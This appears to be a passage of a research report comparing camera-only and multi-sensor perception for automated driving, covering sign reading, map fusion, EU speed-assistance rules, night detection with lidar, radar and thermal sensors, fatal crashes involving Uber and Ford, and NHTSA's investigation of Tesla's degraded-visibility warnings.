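Suppose that 70 of every 100 covered signs have a branch over the important digit from every position on the road, and the other 30 are always readable. A detector would still read the sign in 30% of single images, but the car would miss 70% of the signs, however many looks it gets. Many approaches to a sign would fall between this case and one where every look is independent. If the ten looks amount to three independent views, the chance of missing the sign is 34%.

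Which case applies depends largely on the distance between the cover and the sign. If a sign is 60 cm wide and 3 m to the side of the car, a branch 5 m in front of the sign appears to slide about 70 cm across it as the car drives from 50 m to 15 m away. That is enough to uncover any part of the sign. A twig half a metre in front appears to slide only 7 cm, about half the width of a digit. Mud, snow and stickers don't move relative to the sign at all. These covers, and leaves growing close to the sign, are much nearer to the 70% case than to the 2.8% case.

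An oncoming lorry blocks the car's view of a sign for a moment, while a lorry in the next lane moving at the car's speed can block it until the car has passed the sign.

In the dark, extra frames help because sensor noise changes from frame to frame and the headlights usually light the sign better as the car gets closer. The extra frames help much less if the network was trained only on daytime signs, because it may repeat the same mistake in every frame.

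Evidence from real driving is limited. Lazar and colleagues' system missed 0.32% of signs on urban roads and 1.16% on highways, and they attribute the higher highway rate partly to having fewer frames at higher speed. But on the difficult recordings, their tracker recovered few of the signs the detector missed, which suggests that many of those misses lasted too long for the tracker to fill in.

*Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) tested a system that reads speed limit signs on 35 minutes of driving through roadworks. The system read only 21 of 39 signs, mostly because its readings were unstable in conditions such as night rain and heavy fog. But roadworks repeat their signs, and in nine of the ten clips it read either the first or the second one. If misses were independent, it would miss both signs in about two clips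 out of ten, which is close to the one observed, but ten clips are too few to show whether misses cluster. Repeated signs also help when mud covers one sign, because the next may be clean, while extra frames of the muddy sign would not help.

### When the camera and the map disagree

To look up a speed limit, the car uses satellite positioning to find which road it is on, then reads the limit stored in its map for that stretch. *Modular Traffic Sign Recognition applied to on-vehicle real-time visual detection* (2009) proposed combining the map with a camera, using the map when another vehicle hides a sign and the camera when roadworks bring in a limit that the map lacks.

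If the camera and the map disagree about the speed limit, the software can weigh them by their reliability. Suppose the map's stored limit is right 95% of the time and a clear camera reading is right 98% of the time, and their errors are independent. When exactly one of them is right, the odds favour the camera by about 2.6 to 1. If dirt on the sign cuts the camera's reliability to 80%, the odds favour the map by nearly 5 to 1. In roadworks, where the stored limit might be right only half the time, the odds favour even the dirty reading by 4 to 1. The software therefore needs to estimate how readable the sign is and detect whether the car is driving through roadworks.

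Weighing the map against the camera doesn't help when both are wrong in the same way. *Joint interpretation of on-board vision and static GPS cartography* (2010) found that this can happen when a car takes an exit, which could be because the positioning still places the car on the main road and the last sign the camera read was also for the main road. The paper argues that the order of events is sometimes a better guide than a weighted vote, for example when the map gives a limit of 80 and the camera has read a 50.

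Maps also supply speed limits that cameras can't read because no sign displays them. The map company HERE says this is true of over 60% of European speed limits, according to Sensors and Systems. These limits follow from general rules, such as the default for a built-up area. HERE sells this data, so the figure deserves some caution, but it helps explain why a European car gains more from a map than Wang's tests would suggest. Wang and colleagues found no indication in the manuals or websites of the brands they tested that those cars combine the camera with a map.

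### The European speed-assistance rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the tests for the speed assistance that new cars in the EU must have. The car has to determine the limit within two seconds of passing a sign, by day or night. This applies only if the driver has had a clear view of the sign for at least one second, without blinding sun, fog, heavy rain or snow. The rule also exempts signs partly covered by foliage, snow or dirt, so a car can pass the tests without reading a covered sign.

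In one test of temporary signs, testers put up at least three different speed limit signs that aren't on the car's map, and the car must show the right limit for each. It may use its camera or live information from other vehicles, so a car with only a stored map fails.

The other main test is a 400 km drive on public roads. The car must show the correct speed limit for at least 90% of the distance, and for at least 80% on each of three types of road. At least 15% of the drive, or 60 km, must be in darkness. The car may be wrong for 40 km in total, so it could pass despite being wrong for two thirds of those 60 km, provided it made almost no mistakes by day and spread its errors over different types of road.

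After approval, the maker must offer map updates at least once a year, free for the first seven years. That is frequent enough for most permanent signs but far too slow for roadworks. If the system has no speed limit to show, it must alert the driver, and it may display a guess with a question mark beside it.

Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, checked how well such systems work by driving three cars for about 4,500 miles. As well as measuring distance, it recorded whether each car showed the right limit every time the limit changed. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the results:

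| Car | Correct by distance | Correct when the limit changed |
|---|---|---|
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The MG met the European standard for distance even though it got one change in four wrong. If every error had lasted until the next change, the share of changes a car got wrong would have roughly matched the share of distance. The BMW was wrong at 9.7% of changes but for only 1.6% of the distance, so it must have corrected most of its errors fairly quickly or made them on short stretches of road. An error at a change still matters because that is when the driver most needs the information.

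All three cars also displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. Awan (2026) reported in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework* that such an error can make a car brake or accelerate hard if its cruise control follows the displayed limit. A list of legal limits in the software would prevent readings of nonexistent limits, but it wouldn't stop a car from reading 30 as 80 in a country that uses both.

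The results don't separate camera errors from map errors. Thatcham's engineer mentioned both kinds of problem for the Tesla, which had poorer map data in the countryside and trouble with LED signs. In *Why quality of digital maps matters for Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) compliance*, the map company TomTom claims that its map combined with a camera performs at over 90% in test drives, but this figure also combines the two. It is therefore still unclear how often the stored limit is wrong where the camera can't read the sign.

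### Roadworks and the Waymo closures

Roadworks are the hardest case for a map because they can change a road overnight. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis over a software issue that could let them enter closed construction zones at speed, as Dent (2026) reported in *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*. Some had driven past ramp-closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

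On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026) reports that three cars had entered a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame. The order also cited an incident involving highway patrol cars on Highway 280. Waymo then stopped its freeway rides across the country but kept driving on city streets.

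Later that month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that Waymo blamed "unusual circumstances", said nobody had crashed or been hurt in the closed lanes, and was still working on a fix.

None of these accounts describes a vision failure. The cars may have failed to detect the cones and signs, detected them but given too much weight to a map that showed an open road, or recognised the closure and planned a bad route around it. Better night cameras would help only in the first case. The incidents show that a car with several kinds of sensor and a detailed map can still mishandle a temporary road change, and that Waymo's corrections after May didn't fully solve the problem.

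### Following whole approaches

To find out how often a covered sign changes what a car does, researchers would need records of complete approaches to several thousand such signs. Each record would include the reading from every frame, the stored limit, the limit the car finally used, and its speed after the sign. Someone would also have to check the true limit and note what covered the sign and how far in front of it the cover was. Separate results for day and night would show whether darkness makes misreadings more likely to occur together in the same approach.

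A new Euro NCAP test may soon provide part of this evidence. *On-road driving* describes how the European safety body drives each model more than 2,000 km through at least three countries, with extra sensors to establish the true speed limits. Until 2025 the route was 100 km. If Euro NCAP also labelled covered and temporary signs, it could count how often cars get them wrong. To separate camera errors from map errors, carmakers would have to release both readings, or testers would have to repeat part of the route with the map switched off.

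## Do lidar, radar and thermal cameras close the gap at night?

Maps can't show where pedestrians are, so at night the car has to find them with its own sensors. In direct comparisons on dark scenes, adding lidar to a camera recovers most of the performance the camera loses. Darkness doesn't affect radar either, but conventional radar often can't tell a stopped car from a bridge. None of the extra sensors can reliably read the text on a sign.

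Lidar, radar and thermal cameras help only if the software acts on what they measure. American investigators have examined three fatal night crashes in which none of the cars braked hard before impact, although all of them carried radar and one also had lidar.

### What each sensor measures in the dark

Lidar sends out pulses of infrared laser light and times the reflections, so it doesn't depend on street lighting. In *WorkIng*, a set of recordings of German motorway roadworks, lidar recorded an average of 481 points per car by day and 447 at night.

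That lidar has a range of up to 240 m for surfaces that reflect more than 10% of the light. It scans 128 lines across a vertical angle of 40 degrees, which puts the lines about 27 cm apart at 50 m if they are evenly spaced. Six lines cross a standing adult at that distance, and three at 100 m. About one line crosses a 30 cm tall digit on a speed limit sign at 50 m, which is too few to read it.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that droplets in heavy rain can interfere with lidar. Lidar also records shape but not the colour and texture that a camera captures. *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (2025) notes that this makes similar-looking objects hard to distinguish, especially small or distant ones.

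Radar measures an object's distance by timing radio echoes, and its approach speed from the change in their frequency. The US accident investigators' report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2019) describes a test car whose radars reached 180 m in a beam 20 degrees wide, or 65 m in one 90 degrees wide. Conventional radar locates objects only roughly within its beam. For example, a radar that can separate objects only if they are at least 4 degrees apart will merge those within about 5 m of each other at a distance of 75 m.

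Conventional car radar measures little or no height, so a car stopped under a bridge and the bridge can give similar echoes. The radar can tell a moving car from the bridge by its speed, but a stopped car and the bridge both approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar.

Imaging radar, also called 4D radar, also measures height, as *ESAFusion* (2026) explains. At 100 m, a bridge 5 m above the road is about 3 degrees up, and a good imaging radar can separate it from a car underneath. But the radar's points are sparse and noisy, and detectors that use only this radar generally do worse than those that use lidar. *RAF* (2026) notes that even in clear weather, an echo can bounce off a second surface on its way back, which makes an object appear where there is none.

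A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so a pedestrian in a black coat can stand out on an unlit road. A typical car unit has 640 by 512 pixels. With a 30-degree lens, an adult 100 m away covers roughly 6 by 20 pixels, enough to suggest a person. Pedestrians stand out less on a hot evening, when the road may be as warm as they are, or in a thick coat, which hides much of the body's heat. Ordinary windscreen glass blocks this radiation, so the camera has to be mounted outside, where it gets dirty. The lettering on road signs rarely shows up in thermal images.

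A gated camera sends out an infrared flash and opens its shutter only when light from a chosen distance returns. To photograph everything between 50 and 100 m away, it opens the shutter 0.33 microseconds after the flash and closes it at 0.67 microseconds. This cuts out light that fog scatters back from close to the car. The picture is nearly as detailed as an ordinary camera's, but the range depends on the flash's power and is typically 100 to 200 m. Reflective signs can easily be overexposed.

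Each pixel in an event camera sends a signal when its brightness changes, rather than recording exposures. This almost eliminates blur and gives a dynamic range of around a million to one. The camera still needs light from the scene, so in the dark its range is limited, like an ordinary camera's, and its signals get noisier. It also responds weakly to anything that stays in the same place in the image, as a pedestrian on a collision course with the car almost does until the last moments.

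### Combining a weak camera score with a clear lidar shape

Suppose a pedestrian in a dark coat is 40 m ahead on an unlit road. The camera's detector gives the pedestrian a confidence score of 0.2 and the lidar's detector gives 0.9, with a detection threshold of 0.5. Whether the software detects the pedestrian depends on the stage at which it combines the sensor data.

Early fusion combines the raw measurements from the camera and lidar. The software works out where each lidar point falls in the camera image and attaches the distance to that pixel. A pedestrian's coat may be almost as dark as the wall behind it, but if the coat is 40 m away and the wall is 60 m away, one network can use the difference to find the outline. The sensors must be carefully aligned. If the lidar points half a degree away from where the software assumes, the distances shift sideways by 35 cm at 40 m, which is most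 of the width of a person.

Middle fusion, the method Waymo describes, combines the features that each sensor's encoder extracts, such as edges and solid shapes. Many systems place the camera and lidar features on a grid that represents the road from above. The lidar features for the pedestrian fall in the right square, but the system must estimate distance before it can place the camera features. At 40 m, an estimate 20% too long puts them 8 m behind the pedestrian. *CLOCs-R* (Beuck, 2026) describes this kind of misalignment in BEVFusion, a widely used system. If the network has learned to give dark images less weight, the lidar features can still be enough to detect the pedestrian.

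In late fusion, each detector produces its own boxes and the software then combines them. If the software requires both scores to exceed the threshold, it discards the pedestrian. If it averages the scores, the result is 0.55, just enough to keep the pedestrian. A better method trains a small network to rescore each box. Beuck describes a network that uses the two scores, the overlap between the boxes and the distance to the object. It could learn to give a low camera score little weight when the lidar score is high.

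That method only rescores boxes that the lidar-based detector has already proposed. If the detector had proposed no box for the pedestrian, the car would still have missed them, even with a camera score of 0.9.

### Camera-only and fused systems on the same dark scenes

In *TriLICT*, Zhang, Sier and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of lidar at night. They put a camera and a 128-line lidar on a small wheeled robot and recorded cars and pedestrians by day and at night. Their networks marked every pixel as car, person or background. For cars and for people, they divided the area where the network's marking and the correct one overlapped by the total area the two covered. The average of these two results is the score, called mIoU.

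TriLICT uses middle fusion. One encoder takes the camera image, and another takes a lidar image that records distance and reflected light. The network adds their features together at four scales, from coarse to fine. Zhang and colleagues trained separate versions for day and night, so the camera-only networks for night had learned from night images.

| Network | Sensors | Day | Night | People at night |
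|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriLICT without lidar | Camera | 80.6 | 52.6 | 41.6 |
| SegFormer-B2 | Camera | 81.6 | 56.2 | 49.0 |
| CLFT-Base | Camera and lidar | 79.0 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| TriLICT | Camera and lidar | 80.4 | 74.0 | 74.3 |

Lidar made no difference by day but added 21 points at night, and 33 points for people. The pedestrians at night should have been easier to find because they walked much closer to the robot, with a typical one covering 3,528 pixels, compared with 93 by day. The camera-only networks still did badly with them, even after night training.

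These camera images were unusually dark, though. Most of each scene was nearly black, and the researchers couldn't label it reliably even after brightening the image. A car's headlights would light at least the nearest pedestrians. The labels also came mainly from lidar data, which probably favoured the fused networks, because a small error in transferring an outline to the camera view counts against a camera-only network even when it found the person. The night recordings came from a single session, so the test scenes resembled the training scenes. The gain is too large for these problems to explain fully, but it may well be smaller on a road with headlights.

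In *WorkIng*, by contrast, most of lidar's advantage over the camera at night was also present by day. The detectors had to locate objects in three dimensions. At night, the camera-only detector scored 33 mAP, while lidar scored 78 both alone and with a camera. By day, the camera scored 37, lidar 76 and the two together 75. The camera-only detector's main problem was estimating distance, and it placed the objects it found an average of 0.87 m from their true positions both by day and at night.

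*SARFusion* (2026) reports a similar gap on nuScenes, a standard collection of driving recordings. The same camera-only detector, PETR, scored 37.0 across all conditions, while the best fused system scored 71.1. Only about a tenth of the validation images were taken at night, so darkness can't account for much of that difference. PETR is also an older detector that works mainly from single images, so it is a weak stand-in for a current system trained on millions of hours of video.

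There is less evidence for radar. *MLF-4DRCNet* (2025) compared imaging radar alone with radar and a camera, in dark, normal and bright scenes. Adding the camera improved results in all three, but only modestly in the dark. This suggests that most of the combined system's performance in the dark came from radar, though the comparison had no camera-only system. *Sparse4D-Radar* (2026) found that camera-only detectors lost a lot of accuracy in difficult conditions, and presents radar with a camera as a cheaper alternative to lidar.

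Small differences in night scores deserve little weight. *Selection, Not Fusion* (2026) tested a system that estimates distances from radar and camera data. It used the nuScenes dataset, which has 5,282 daytime validation images and only 587 from the night. The system won every daytime comparison, but its rank at night changed when the researchers retrained it from a different random starting point. TriLICT's 21-point gain is far larger than the variation between its own camera-only runs, which was typically about 1 point.

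Neither TriLICT nor *WorkIng* tested a detector with a thermal, gated or event camera. But Zhang and colleagues used a short-wave infrared camera to help label the night scenes, which suggests some infrared cameras can record people an ordinary camera misses.

### When the camera makes the lidar worse

Adding a second sensor can also make results worse. On the *WorkIng* night recordings, lidar alone found objects as well as lidar with a camera, and it estimated their size and direction more accurately. On a combined score that includes those errors, lidar alone got 81.6 and the fused system got 77.7. The researchers suspect that the camera added noise that the fusion didn't fully suppress, especially in the dark.

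Different training changed the result. These are the night mAP scores for three sets of training data:

| Training data | Camera | Lidar | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadworks | 33 | 78 | 78 |
| Other roads only | 7 | 45 | 24 |
| Roadworks, other roads and simulated roadworks | 44 | 86 | 88 |

When the detectors had not been trained on roadworks, adding a camera to the lidar cut the night score from 45 to 24. The daytime score fell further, from 45 to 8, so the drop came from a mismatch between the training and test data and had little to do with darkness. With the most varied training, lidar and camera together scored slightly higher at night than lidar alone, so the camera evidently helped once the network had seen enough examples. These night scores exclude pedestrians.

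This supports part of Tesla's complaint about conflicts between sensors. A fused network doesn't automatically ignore a sensor that has become unreliable. *SARFusion* tries to fix this by weighting each sensor according to the scene, and reports better results than the systems it was compared with in every degraded condition tested. The weights for lidar and radar need adjusting as well as those for cameras, because snow, rain and fog can degrade them too, as *RAF* notes.

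### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had a lidar on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat at the wheel to supervise the automated driving system. The road was dry and had street lighting.

The radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 108 m away and travelling at 44 mph. A car at that speed needs about 38 m to stop if it brakes hard after a half-second delay, so the radar detected her at nearly three times the necessary distance.

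NTSB's timeline shows how the software wasted it:

| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Labelled the woman a vehicle, from radar |
| 5.2 | Labelled her an unknown object, from lidar |
| 4.2 | Labelled her a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Labelled her a bicycle and predicted that she would stay still |
| 2.5 | Predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
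| 1.5 | Labelled her an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Labelled her a bicycle in the car's path and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually |

Every time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking across the road. It treated an unknown object as stationary, and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

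Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before braking when it recognised an emergency, because of concern about false alarms. If a collision was still unavoidable by then, the car would not brake hard merely to reduce the impact. It hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked hard as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit her at about 18 mph.

The woman appears in the forward camera's recording only about 2 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 38 m. A camera-only car that reacted at once could barely have stopped. Radar and lidar gave the Uber car much more warning, so the crash is a poor argument for removing them. It also shows that detecting an object early is of little use if the software keeps restarting its analysis of the object. NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that visibility was considerably better than it appears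 in the recordings, so a better camera might also have detected her sooner.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator being distracted by her phone, and it criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

Uber's system had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. Volvo simulated what its own radar and camera would have done. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. But the simulation assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so it didn't test how well they would have worked in the dark.

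### Two night crashes with Ford BlueCruise

Ford's BlueCruise driver-assistance system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on approved motorways, but they must keep watching the road. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise engaged hit stationary cars. The crash in San Antonio on 24 February 2024 killed one person, and the one in Philadelphia eight days later killed two. Each Ford had a forward camera and five radars. Both were travelling at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked.

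Data recorded by the Philadelphia car show that its camera system registered no threat. The software failed to respond to the stopped Hyundai even though the camera had captured it, about 30 m ahead, in a small image saved one second before impact. The combined camera and radar system first registered the Hyundai 0.4 seconds before impact, at 15 m. It gave this detection a confidence of 0, while emergency braking required 5. The NTSB thinks the detection probably came from radar alone.

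The data don't include the raw radar echoes, so it's unclear whether the radar picked up the Hyundai earlier and the software filtered it out. Either way, the warning came far too late for the car to stop, since stopping from 72 mph takes about 90 m.

Ford had also designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph, because it worried that the sensors might mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car and brake suddenly in fast traffic. Emergency braking, a separate system, stayed active above that speed, but Ford told investigators that it wouldn't expect the current generation of camera and radar systems to respond to a stationary car at night in such conditions.

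The San Antonio car didn't save its sensor data, possibly because the crash cut the power. Its emergency braking was on but never activated. The car it hit probably had its tail lights and hazard lights on, and the road had street lighting, so darkness may have mattered less than speed and the difficulty of recognising a stationary object.

The NTSB blamed both crashes mainly on the drivers. One driver was distracted, probably by the navigation screen. The other was impaired by alcohol, probably distracted by a phone, and driving at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. A car needs about 39 m to stop from 45 mph, less than half the distance it needs from 72 mph.

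### How much of the camera-only case survives

Musk asked which sensor takes precedence when they disagree. In the Ford that crashed in Philadelphia, the camera did. It detected no threat, and the radar signal alone wasn't enough to make the car brake. Giving the radar precedence would have caused more needless braking for signs and bridges. Ford's radar measured speed well but identified stationary objects poorly, so the car was still weak in this situation with both sensors.

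Lidar would probably have helped more, because it directly measures the shape and position of a stationary car, but nobody tested it in these circumstances. Imaging radar might also help by distinguishing cars from bridges. The crashes are evidence against relying on conventional radar to compensate for what a camera misses, but much weaker evidence against adding sensors in general.

Cost is a stronger objection for private cars than for robotaxis, which can spread the price of their sensors over many more hours of driving. In a private car, the same money might do more good if spent on better headlights and training. TriLICT's results give some support to this, since the best and worst camera-only networks differed by 9 points on the same night images. But even the best was 18 points behind the fused network, so better software closed only part of the gap on scenes that dark.

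### Putting every sensor on one car

A fair comparison would use one car fitted with a camera, imaging radar, lidar and a thermal camera. The car would approach unlit parked cars and dummies in dark clothing at 40 and 60 mph, using ordinary headlights, with and without oncoming glare, on dry and rainy nights. Surveyors would measure the position of every obstacle beforehand, so that the reference positions didn't depend on the sensors being tested.

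Separate teams would then each build the best system they could, one using only the camera and the others using the camera plus one other sensor. The camera-only team could use video and as much training data as it wanted. Every team would tune its system to the same rate of needless braking on ordinary roads, since otherwise a system could win by braking for everything. The main result would be how far from each obstacle the car decided to brake, which would include software failures like the one in Tempe.

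The test should also record whether the sensors miss the same obstacles. Suppose the camera's detector and the lidar's each miss 100 obstacles in 10,000 approaches. If they have 40 of those misses in common, combining their detections can at best cut the misses from 100 to 40.

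## Can a car tell that it cannot see, and warn in time?

If the camera and the lidar both miss an obstacle, comparing their outputs won't reveal the mistake. The car needs some other sign that its view is poor, so that it can slow down or warn its driver. Degradation detection software looks for these signs. It can often recognise a blocked or dazzled camera, because the picture looks wrong. Poor visibility in the dark is harder to detect, because even a working camera records a mostly black picture on an unlit road.

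The best-documented failures involve Tesla's driver-assistance system. American investigators have identified nine crashes in poor visibility and found that the system warned drivers only just before the crash or not at all. The conditions included glare, fog and dust, so these crashes are indirect evidence about night driving.

### Confident and wrong

A detector's score measures how much a patch of the image resembles a pedestrian. It does not measure whether the camera could have recorded a pedestrian there. On an empty road in daylight, the detector gives every patch a score near 0. On a dark road, it may also give a score near 0 to a real pedestrian whose coat matches the background, and the planner then receives the same empty list as it would for the empty road.

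A network can also give a wrong answer a very high confidence score. In the earlier example of the 30 and 80 signs, the score depended on d, the evidence for one limit minus the evidence for the other. When d is 2, the score is 0.88. If glare creates an edge three times as strong as any in the training images, d could rise to 6 and the score to 0.998, because many networks respond roughly in proportion to the strength of the edge. The score can therefore rise as an image becomes less like the ones the network was trained on.

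Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2019) proved in *Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* that, for a very common type of network, scaling up almost any input eventually pushes the confidence towards 100%. Camera pixels have a maximum value, so real pictures can't be scaled up indefinitely, but the result explains why a high confidence score is poor evidence that a picture is normal.

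Engineers can correct some overconfidence by comparing scores with results. If only 70% of the boxes that score 0.9 turn out to be right, the software can report 0.7 instead. But a correction worked out on daytime drives may be wrong at night.

### Ways to notice a bad view

The most direct method is an image-quality classifier, a small network that learns from pictures labelled as clear, foggy, dazzled or blocked. It can use simple clues. Glare turns a large area white, fog lowers the contrast of distant objects, and mud on the lens leaves a blurred patch that stays still while the scene moves past.

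These clues work less well at night. A classifier that treats black areas as a fault will raise alarms on every country road, but one that learns to accept them will also accept a black area with a pedestrian in it. The software can instead measure how far ahead it can follow the lane markings. If it loses them at 40 m, a car doing 60 mph is going too fast, since it needs about 65 m to stop. But lane markings are usually reflective and a black coat isn't, so this check can overestimate how far away the car would detect a person.

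Disagreement between networks could also serve as a warning. NIST tested this method on simulated approaches to a stop sign. If five networks score a shape at 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the car has reason to slow down even though the average is below 0.5. The method fails when all the networks make the same mistake, which is most likely when the image contains almost no trace of the object.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) compared disagreement among networks with other ways of estimating uncertainty on increasingly corrupted images. Groups of networks did best overall, but the estimates got worse as the corruption increased. A car's warning would therefore be least reliable in the worst conditions.

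Software can also check whether an input resembles the training data. It records the typical value and spread of the network's internal features on training images, then measures how far a new image is from them. With two features, the distance is

D = √[((x₁ − m₁)/s₁)² + ((x₂ − m₂)/s₂)²]

where x is the new value, m the training average and s the usual spread. Suppose one feature tracks sharpness, with an average of 50 and a spread of 10, and the other tracks contrast, with an average of 20 and a spread of 4. A foggy picture with values of 30 and 8 is 2 spreads low on the first and 3 on the second, so D is 3.6. If nearly all training images have a D below 3, the software flags it. Real systems use hundreds of features and allow for those that vary together.

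An alarm that flags unfamiliar images can go off when the picture is clear (for example, a camel on a sunny road) and fail to go off when a familiar-looking picture hides a pedestrian. Training on night images helps a detector find people in the dark, but it also makes dark pictures familiar, so the alarm is less likely to go off at night.

Cross-checks between sensors measure the problem more directly. Suppose a camera normally detects 95% of the pedestrian-sized objects that the lidar finds within 50 m. If it detects only 12 of the last 20, when 19 would be normal, the probability of doing that badly by chance is about three in a million, assuming misses are independent. Something is probably wrong with one of the sensors, and if the radar data matches the lidar data, the problem is probably in the camera.

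A car with only cameras can compare the cameras' overlapping views or check its earlier frames. If a parked car first appears in its detections at 20 m, and nothing was blocking the view before that, the software should have found it sooner. A late detection like this can reveal that the view is poor, but only after the car has come close to something.

### How many false alarms will a driver put up with?

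All these methods produce a score, and engineers have to choose how high it must be before the car gives a warning. Suppose a car drives for 100,000 minutes and its cameras can't see well enough in 100 of them. For someone who drives an hour a day, that is about four and a half years. An invented but plausible detector might give these results:

| Score needed for a warning | Bad minutes caught | Bad minutes missed | False alarms | Share of warnings that are genuine |
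|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 86% |
| 0.7 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 46% |
| 0.5 | 97 | 3 | 1,000 | 9% |

At the lowest warning threshold, the car catches almost every failure, but the driver gets about four false alarms a week and will probably learn to ignore the warnings. Raising the threshold to its highest setting makes the warnings believable, but the car then misses 40% of the failures. Minutes with a failure are so rare that false alarms in even 1% of the other minutes far outnumber the real warnings.

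A higher threshold also delays the warnings the detector does give, so a detector that seems to warn too late may just have its threshold set too high. If the score starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.1 a second as the car drives into a low sun, it reaches a threshold of 0.5 after 2 seconds and one of 0.9 after 6. At 60 mph, the car travels 107 m in those 4 seconds.

### The Tesla investigation

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system despite its name. Tesla developed software for FSD to detect degraded visibility in mid-2021, when it began to drop radar, and sent the software to new and existing cars.

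On 28 November 2023 a Tesla using FSD killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began work on an update to the detection software the next day, according to Electrek.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, covering about 2.4 million cars and four crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), sent to Tesla that November, named sun glare, fog and airborne dust as the conditions of concern. It also suggested that the drivers might not have known that they had to decide where and when FSD was suitable.

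On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Sriram and Shepardson of Reuters described as a required step before the agency can seek a recall. By then the agency had identified nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another. With newer models added, the case covered 3,203,754 cars. Electrek says an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, so this one could run until September 2027.

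When NHTSA upgraded its investigation of Tesla's FSD, it issued two summaries, both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). In the summary closing the first phase, NHTSA concludes that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

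Tesla concluded that the updated software "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. This is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and the update apparently wouldn't have changed the other six. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. In its opening summary of the second phase, the agency extended its concern to the updated version and added six more incidents for analysis. The true number of crashes may be higher still, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently.

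### "Radar Saves Us"

On 2 July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, with answers due by 12 August. Failing to answer fully could cost Tesla up to $27,874 a day, to a maximum of about $139 million.

In one request, NHTSA asked Tesla for the messages, tests and data behind "Radar Saves Us", an unpublished internal document that Tesla had given the agency earlier. NHTSA thinks the document is relevant to changes to the degradation detection and to what Tesla understood about the limits of relying on cameras. In Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026), Lambert argues that it almost certainly shows radar catching things that cameras miss. The title suggests this, but we can't tell from it which situations Tesla studied or how often radar helped.

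Lambert also quotes private messages in which Musk accepted that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision". Musk argued that no such radar existed and that ordinary radar added more noise than useful signal. The weaknesses of conventional radar give his argument some support, but imaging radar has since partly undermined it.

Another request is for Tesla's reasons for changing its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removing the chime in 2024. Those reasons aren't public. Tesla may have wanted to make frequent or false alerts less annoying, which would be reasonable, but a driver who is looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow message.

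Other NHTSA requests concern the trade-off in the table above. The agency asks for the thresholds and error counts for two versions of what Tesla calls its "Vision Failsafe", which seems to be an image-quality classifier. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real hazards. The answers would be much better evidence of how well the software works than nine crashes are.

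On 5 August Tesla asked for more time on eight of the requests, including those about "Radar Saves Us" and the details of individual crashes. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for those eight to 23 September. Answers about the alert's colour and the Vision Failsafe were still due on 12 August. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or a decision to close the case.

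The public may never see much of the evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for all of one earlier response. In March 2026, Tesla also requested confidentiality for marked material in a submission about eight reported incidents.

### Tesla's defence

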